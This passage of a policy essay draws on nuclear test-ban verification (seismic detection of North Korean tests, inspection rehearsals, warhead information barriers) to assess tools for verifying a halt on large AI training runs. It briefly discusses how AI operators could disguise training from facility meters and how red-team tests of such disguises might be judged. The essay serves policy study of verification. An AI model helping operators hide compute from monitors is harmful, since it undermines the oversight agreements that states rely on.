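False alarms also took time to resolve. On 1 August 1986, during a Soviet moratorium on testing, seismometers recorded a disturbance near the test sites on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island group with few earthquakes. Data from nearby stations did not identify the source, but data from distant stations eventually showed that it was an earthquake, Smith reported in *Geosciences*. The analysis did not appear until September 1989, and an inquiry that long would be of little use for verifying a three-month training run.

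The network's main record against real nuclear explosions comes from North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017. Its seismic stations detected all six, including the first, which released less than a kiloton when many stations were not yet in place. The network detected radioactive gas less reliably. A Canadian station picked some up about two weeks after the 2006 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test and took about 55 days to detect any after the 2013 test.

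Seismic waves also carry information about what caused them. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward, while an earthquake mostly makes rock slide along a fault. In the test of 9 September 2016, 62% of the energy was consistent with outward expansion and 6% with sliding, according to *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion*. For the test of 3 September 2017, which was nearly nine times as strong by the same measure, the figures were 53% and 20%.

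Gas can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, but it is a poor measure of yield. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* compared gas readings from one North Korean test with simulations. A yield of 5–8 kilotons fitted best, but the measurement errors allowed for 1 to 10 kilotons.

If the six tests count as independent trials, detecting all six is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%. All six took place at a single test site, and the government responsible announced each one. The record is therefore strong evidence that the network detects open tests of this size, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a test that a state tried to muffle.

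The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow on-site inspections of suspicious events once it enters into force. The treaty's preparatory commission rehearsed one in Jordan in November and December 2014. Over about five weeks, some 40 inspectors searched almost 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for signs of a fictional nuclear test, using 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty permits. The exercise tested whether a team could transport its equipment, negotiate access and narrow down a large area in time. Because the organisers invented the nuclear test and supplied the clues, the exercise could not measure how often inspectors would find a real test.

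### Mock warheads and information barriers

Trials of warhead-checking equipment had to satisfy the host as well as the inspector. An inspector wants to know that a container holds a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal secrets of its design. Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed host, Britain played the inspector, and a mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries also developed an information barrier, a device that makes the measurement internally and shows only a green or red light.

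The host may fear that such a device secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector may fear that it always shows green. One answer is to build several identical devices, choose one at random for the inspection and let the parties take another apart. The inspector can also try the device on objects that should fail.

Physicists at Princeton tested a different idea in 2016 with steel and aluminium blocks. The host first loads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern that the genuine object should produce. When neutrons pass through a matching object, the two patterns add up to a uniform result that reveals nothing about its design. If someone has moved or replaced a block, the result is not uniform.

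These trials support running an AI verification tool inside the operator's facility and releasing only an agreed result. They are weaker evidence about detection, since cobalt and metal blocks are only substitutes for a warhead. AI testers have an easier task because they can use real commercial models and ask the operator whether secrets leaked. But a data centre's work changes every day and needs constant checks, whereas a warhead keeps its design and needs only occasional ones. The timing of constant checks could also reveal the operator's schedule.

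### Where the comparison fails

Seismologists had about two thousand past nuclear explosions to study, although the record has gaps. SIPRI's *Nuclear Explosions 1945–1998* often combines several sources for one explosion because no single source gave all the details. Public records of large AI training runs are far fewer and lack the detail needed by a tool that uses facility meters.

The physics of an explosion also stays the same, so once seismologists have measured how rock near Semipalatinsk carries waves, they can use the result for decades. A correction for a data centre may last only until the chips or software change.

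A state can also alter the signal from a secret nuclear test. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The method is real, but the state has to find suitable rock, excavate the chamber and contain the radioactive material without attracting attention. An AI operator can change a training schedule in software and try again the next day, and this difference weakens the case for copying the nuclear precedent more than any other.

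Other differences help the verifier of a halt. An explosion is over almost at once, but a power meter can record about 26,000 five-minute windows during a three-month training run, even if many are similar. Permitted inference provides calibration data every day, much as earthquakes do for seismometers, and small training runs would too under many versions of a halt.

Large tests of AI verification tools are also much cheaper than nuclear tests. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, five minutes on 100,000 chips costs about $17,000, so 59 such tests would cost about $1 million before preparation and supervision. The joint explosion in Nevada cost $25 million in 1988. AI testers could vary the model, network and disguise dozens of times, whereas seismologists had only two joint explosions to learn from.

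The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, objects more fundamentally that it is a category error to apply the counting and capping methods of arms control to AI, a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, energy and talent. This objection only partly applies to a training halt, which limits an activity that verifiers can measure in computing operations. But businesses and armies use the same chips, so monitoring them exposes far more than monitoring a nuclear test site, and states may give up more by accepting a limit.

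### Lessons for testing AI tools

Daley starts with a dispute in 1963, when the Soviet Union would accept three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Technical trials can give states a detection rate, but the states still have to decide whether it is good enough.

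His main concern is a cycle in which protecting secrets and verifying compliance undermine each other. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the fear of espionage worse. Better AI analysis can intensify the cycle because it extracts both secrets and evidence of cheating from the same data.

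Daley therefore wants testers to measure what a tool leaks as well as what it detects, and to give the inspected state proof of what the verifier collected and kept. He acknowledges that current evidence covers only six narrow verification tasks and does not show that such filtering would work against a state. He also proposes tests with agreed assumptions about the cheat, disclosed funding, independent replication and published error ranges. A trusted panel would review sensitive attacks and release its conclusions but not the methods. The long dispute over Soviet yields supports this proposal, because van der Vink and Paine found that the institutions judging whether the treaties were verifiable also opposed further limits on testing.

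In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn AI researchers against mixing two nuclear models. The IAEA checks that material inside a country's civilian programme stays there, while arms-control treaties let states check one another's promises. An AI halt between rivals would resemble arms control, though checks on individual data centres might borrow IAEA methods. Panda and McKeon see politics, more than technology, as the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification.

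They also advise against planning around the worst case, which seems to conflict with judging a tool by the disguise it detects least often. States can reconcile the two by using the disguise the tool detected least often in red-team tests, and by asking anyone who fears a worse one to demonstrate it to a trusted panel. This would stop fear of an untested disguise from blocking an agreement indefinitely, though it would not rule out unknown disguises.

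Both essays recommend starting technical work before a political agreement is in sight. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the test-ban network. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national trials or unofficial ones. Unofficial work also has a precedent. In May 1986, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan.
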